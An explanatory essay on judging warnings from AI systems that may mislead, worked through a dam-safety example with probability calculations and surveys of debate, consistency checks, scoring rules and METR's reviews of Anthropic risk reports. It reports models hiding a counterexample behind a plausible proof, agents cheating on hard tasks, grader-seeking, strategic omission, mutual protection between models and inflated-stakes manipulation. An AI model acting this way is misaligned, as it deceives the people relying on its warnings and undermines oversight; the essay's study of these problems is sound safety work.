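Models sometimes give an answer that conflicts with their own reasoning. During its training, Claude Opus 4 had to prove that one expression is never larger than another for any three numbers. It found that this is false when all three are −1, since the first expression is then 18 and the second is 0. But its answer left this out and gave a plausible-looking proof. Anthropic could see the problem because the model's reasoning was visible. A proof checker would also have rejected the answer, but no such tool exists for most warnings.

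Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training models on human approval made them more convincing but no better at the tasks. People with limited time became 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer on reading questions and 18 points more likely on programming tasks.

More recent evidence supports this. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that AI agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. On a hard version of one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. The tasks were chosen for their difficulty, so the rate on ordinary work is probably much lower.

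An AI's cheating could come from a habit of finishing tasks by any means and have no link to what its grader wants. Højmark and colleagues tested for that link in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. Someone who receives a warning from an AI therefore has reason to ask what kind of warnings its graders rewarded.

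One possible remedy is to examine the model's internal activity for signs that it is misleading us. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the question, then trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity. The best detector recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful settings, but only 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. Questions about a danger that no human understands would probably be harder still. The researchers also knew what to look for because they had created the errors themselves.

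### How much a suspicion changes the calculation

At the dam, a warning raised the probability of a flaw from 1% to 16.8%, provided the system's error rates held. If there is a 10% chance that the system would warn whatever the sensors showed, a flawed dam would get a warning 82% of the time, and a sound one 13.6% of the time. The likelihood ratio then falls from 20 to 6, and the probability of a flaw after a warning falls from 16.8% to 5.7%.

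A small suspicion matters this much because the warning is also evidence about the system. An honest system warns at fewer than 5% of dams, while the suspect one warns at every dam. A warning therefore raises the chance that the system is the kind that always warns from 10% to 70%.

| Chance that the system warns regardless | Probability of a flaw after a warning | Best choice without a drill | Best choice with a drill |
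|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8% | Empty | Drill first |
| 10% | 5.7% | Empty | Drill first |
| 30% | 2.6% | Leave full | Drill first |
| 60% | 1.5% | Leave full | Drill first |
| 90% | 1.1% | Leave full | Leave full |

An operator who cannot drill to test the warning should stop acting on it once the suspicion passes about 12%. If drilling is possible, it is worth doing until the suspicion passes about 82%, as long as the dam is unlikely to fail in the meantime. People who disagree sharply about whether to trust an AI can therefore still agree to test what it reports.

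These limits depend on the kind of deception the operator suspects. If the system might warn only about sound dams and stay silent about flawed ones, drilling stops being worthwhile once the operator thinks this deception is about 39% likely.

A system that might hide flaws would give fewer warnings at flawed and sound dams alike, so the likelihood ratio of a warning would still be 20, and the operator should take it as seriously as before. Its silence would be less reassuring. Suppose 3% of dams of a riskier type have flaws, which is enough to justify drilling without a warning. Silence from an honest system would lower the probability of a flaw to 0.6%, and the operator could skip the drilling. But if the chance that the system hides flaws is above about 21%, the operator should drill despite the silence.

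The same reasoning applies when one AI assesses another. If people suspect that models from the same developer protect each other, they have reason to discount one model's approval of another, but not its warnings. For example, in Anthropic's risk report, Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its own models, and any criticism in that review deserves more weight than any reassurance.

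A misleading system might also choose when to warn. It could raise a false alarm during a drought, when emptying the reservoir could cost $200 million instead of $50 million. At that cost, the action threshold would rise from 5% to 20%, and even a warning from a fully trusted system would not justify emptying it without a test.

### Warnings that use up the money for tests

Suppose the operator trusts the system, drills after its warning, and finds sound rock. The probability of a flaw falls from 16.8% to 2.2%. The system then warns again. If the operator treats this as fresh evidence and multiplies the odds by another 20, the probability rises to 31%. Emptying the reservoir at once is better than drilling when the probability is above 28.6%, so the system can outweigh the drilling result just by repeating its warning.

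A second warning based on the same sensor readings adds almost no evidence, so it would be a mistake to count it separately. The probability should stay near 2.2%, which might justify a second borehole but not emptying the reservoir. The operator should ask what has changed since the first warning, and treat the second as new evidence only if it is based on new readings or a new analysis.

False warnings can also do harm when nobody believes them. An agency with 1,000 dams would expect about 48 warnings from an honest system, 8 of them true. If it can afford 50 drillings a year, it would drill at all 48 dams and find about 7 of the flaws. Now suppose the system adds warnings at 100 sound dams. About 5% of the 148 warnings are true, so each would be worth a drilling if it were the only one. But the agency can check only a third of them, and if it picks at random, it will find between 2 and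 3 flaws.

Limiting the number of warnings would help, because the system would have to leave some out. It could still waste its allowance on sound dams, but the results would show this. An honest system's warnings are true about one time in six, so 50 drillings should reveal 7 or 8 flaws. Finding only 2 would strongly suggest that something was wrong, although the agency would already have spent the year's budget.

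An operator can learn faster with fewer dams. Suppose the system with a 10% chance of being one that warns regardless of a dam's condition warns at the first dam it assesses. If drilling there finds sound rock, the chance that it warns regardless rises to 73%. A warning at a second dam would still barely justify drilling. If drilling there also finds sound rock, the chance rises to 98%, and the operator should ignore a warning at a third dam. The operator would then have lost only $10 million, but would also ignore a true warning.

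This calculation applies only to a system that warns about every dam, so it does not apply if the system stays silent about even one. A system that mixed true and false warnings would be much harder to identify.

### When the source names the stakes

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks Blaise Pascal, a founder of probability theory, to hand over his wallet in return for a huge reward the next day. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But the mugger can always name a reward so large that giving him the wallet has the higher expected value, and Pascal eventually hands it over.

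An AI could do the same with a threatened loss. Suppose the dam's system also warns that a collapse would set off a chain of disasters costing $1 trillion, and the operator gives this a chance of one in 1,000. The expected loss from a collapse roughly doubles, from $1 billion to $2 billion, and the action threshold falls from 5% to 2.5%. If the claimed loss is $1 quadrillion and the operator still gives it a chance of one in 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.005%. At that threshold, the operator should empty the reservoir even if the warning is no evidence that the dam has a flaw.

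The operator can reject that figure because it exceeds all the wealth in the world, but it is better not to rely on the system for the size of the loss. Engineers can map which towns a flood would reach and estimate the damage, and the operator can use their estimate instead. This solves the problem for many dangers, but nobody can estimate the damage this way for a new kind of weapon or an AI that might escape human control.

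The economist Robin Hanson suggested that people should find a claim less likely the more people it supposedly affects. If the probability the operator assigns to a claim falls tenfold whenever the claimed loss rises tenfold, then claiming a larger loss doesn't raise the expected loss. This is reasonable for a source that may mislead, since it can easily exaggerate the number. But the probability shouldn't necessarily fall at exactly that rate, and some enormous dangers are real. Someone who applied the rule too strictly might reject a true claim even after seeing good evidence for it.

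Ignoring every probability below some limit, such as one in a million, would also stop the mugger. However, an agency with 10,000 dams, each with a risk just under that limit, could then ignore a total risk of almost 1%. The rule also wouldn't affect most AI warnings, including the one at the dam, because their probabilities are far above one in a million. A low probability of a large loss is an ordinary reason for caution. It starts to resemble Pascal's mugging when the case for acting depends almost entirely on the claimed size of the loss and only the source vouches for that claim.

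Another reply is to cap how much any loss can count. With a cap of $10 billion, no claim could push the dam's action threshold below 0.5%. But the operator would then treat losing a city and losing a country as equally bad.

People who receive an extraordinary warning from an AI can avoid both ignoring it and giving in by asking the AI to suggest an inexpensive test whose result they can read for themselves. The US government took a similar approach after August 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The government set up a committee, which first provided $6,000 for materials to study the reaction. The amount was arguably far too small, but the approach was sound because the experiments could show whether the claim was plausible before anyone spent billions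 on it. People should be more suspicious if an AI insists on immediate, irreversible action and can suggest no test.

### Making two AIs argue

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed another way to test an AI's claims. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which one wins. At the dam, one AI might argue that a group of sensors shows water eroding the foundation. The other disputes the step it considers weakest, such as the claim that pressure rose before the last heavy rain. They argue about that step in more detail until the dispute depends on one reading that an engineer can look up.

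The engineer never has to follow the whole argument. The hope is that a false claim depends on at least one false step, and that an opponent trying to win will find it. Training could then reward honesty, because an AI defending a false position would usually lose.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the debating models could read and quote but the judges could not see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker AI models as judges and a wider range of tasks. Debate was consistently better than listening to a single AI that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the judge already had the same information as the debaters, debate had no consistent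 advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

Debate therefore seems most useful when the AIs have read something the judge has not and can point to the passage that matters. It is less promising for a warning like REDMOD's cancer flags, where the models could not point to anything a radiologist would recognise.

Long arguments can also hide mistakes. Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a debater could build an argument containing a mistake that the opponent could not locate. The opponent may be sure the conclusion is wrong and still lose, because every step looks plausible. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras changed the rules so that one AI breaks the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can then win without needing far more computing power than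 its opponent, but only if small errors in those estimates do not change the overall answer much. A warning that depends on a delicate chain of reasoning may not meet that condition.

Two debaters may also make the same mistake, as other pairs of AI models often do. If both misread a faulty sensor in the same way, neither will challenge the other. If training has given both the same reason to mislead, they may avoid the weak point in the argument.

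### Asking the same question in different ways

An AI's answers should be consistent with each other. The chance that a dam fails within a year cannot be lower than the chance that it fails within a month, and the AI should locate a flaw in the same part of the dam when someone rotates the map. An engineer can check for such contradictions without knowing whether the dam is sound.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). A chess program that plays better than any human sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 made forecasts in which sports records got worse over time, which is impossible. A 2025 study by Paleka and colleagues found that AI forecasters with more consistent probabilities tended to be more accurate.

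A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but consistent answers can all be false. For example, the email to the FDA gave 142 serious side effects as 5.0% of patients, and the company's planned figure of 87 as 3.1%. Both percentages fit a trial of about 2,800 people, and the difference between the counts is the 55 cases that the executives supposedly meant to hide. The numbers agree because the evidence in the test was made to be consistent.

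Questioners can ask several copies of an AI separately where the flaw is, and the answers will differ if each copy made its answer up at random. But copies with the same training may all make up the same story. An AI that reports what people would believe can also be consistent, as long as people's beliefs are consistent. Consistency checks are therefore better at finding careless errors than at finding deliberate or learned deception.

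### Paying for claims that prove true

If someone eventually finds out whether a warning was true, a developer can reward the AI for accuracy. Under one common rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the danger was real and 0 if it was not. Suppose the evidence supports a 17% chance that the danger is real. Reporting 17% gives an average penalty of 0.14, while reporting 90% gives 0.67. Reporting the probability that the evidence supports always gives the lowest average penalty.

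The rule doesn't work for a warning that nobody can ever check. Developers may then reward an AI by how much its information changes a person's view. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows how this can encourage an AI to leave things out. In the paper's example, a person starts with a 10% belief that an event will happen. One fact raises this to 40%, and a second lowers it to 20%.

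An AI that knows both facts gives the better-informed answer by revealing both. But if its reward depends on the probability the person now assigns to an event that seems more likely, it gets a larger reward by revealing only the first fact, twice as large under the example's scoring rule. Everything the AI reports is true, so checking each statement would not expose the omission.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting people get more information about a claim before deciding what it is worth. Another AI could earn a reward by supplying a fact the first one left out, which would also reduce the first AI's reward for omitting it. They acknowledge that their method for training AI this way is still imperfect. It also needs at least one source that knows the missing fact and has a reason to reveal it.

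An operator could instead check a random share of warnings. Suppose the operator drills to check one warning in ten, and an unchecked false warning earns the AI some reward. To deter false warnings, the penalty for one exposed by drilling must be more than nine times that reward. This may discourage routine false alarms, but it will not reliably stop a system that gives accurate warnings for years and then misleads people once, when the decision matters most, because by then it may have little to lose from a later penalty.

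### A reviewer who has seen more than the public

AI companies also publish claims about whether their own models might mislead people or cause harm. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI having goals its developers did not intend) was low. Few outsiders can check this conclusion, so Anthropic had METR review its argument.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the conclusion as their best guess, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

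That last doubt matters because a test provides little reassurance if it would give the same result whether the risk was high or low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's methods would find a low risk 95% of the time if it were low and 80% of the time if it were high. A finding of low risk would then reduce the chance that the risk is high only from 20% to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show how reviewers can accept a conclusion while finding the evidence for it weak.

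A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. Someone who remembers only that the risk is low would miss the reason for it, which matters because a judgment based on limited capabilities can go out of date when the next model arrives. A judgment based on strong evidence of good alignment might last longer.

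The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and some of these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Outsiders can learn this from the review, but they still have to trust METR about how serious the examples were.

METR's independence also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues say they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and that their review was fairly light. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. A favourable review is weaker evidence if the company could have blocked an unfavourable one. But the published criticism is harsh enough to suggest that Anthropic was not using its veto to protect its reputation.

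METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was more restricted. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. For its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR had read an unredacted version of the risk report, including five passages that the public could not see.

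Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR and co-wrote *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, accepts that readers must trust reviewers not to lie, but argues that readers should not have to trust reviewers' judgment on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence lets other researchers reach their own conclusions and makes it easier to notice a reviewer who is incompetent or too friendly to the company.

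This argument is strongest where reviewers agree with a company's conclusion but not with its reasons. METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May about an earlier Anthropic report on the risk from AI that automates research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report gave too little evidence to show this. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether METR's agreement rests on good private information or on a general impression of what current models can do.

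When a company will not allow full publication, reviewers can at least describe what is missing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers which conclusions they have to take on trust. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it.
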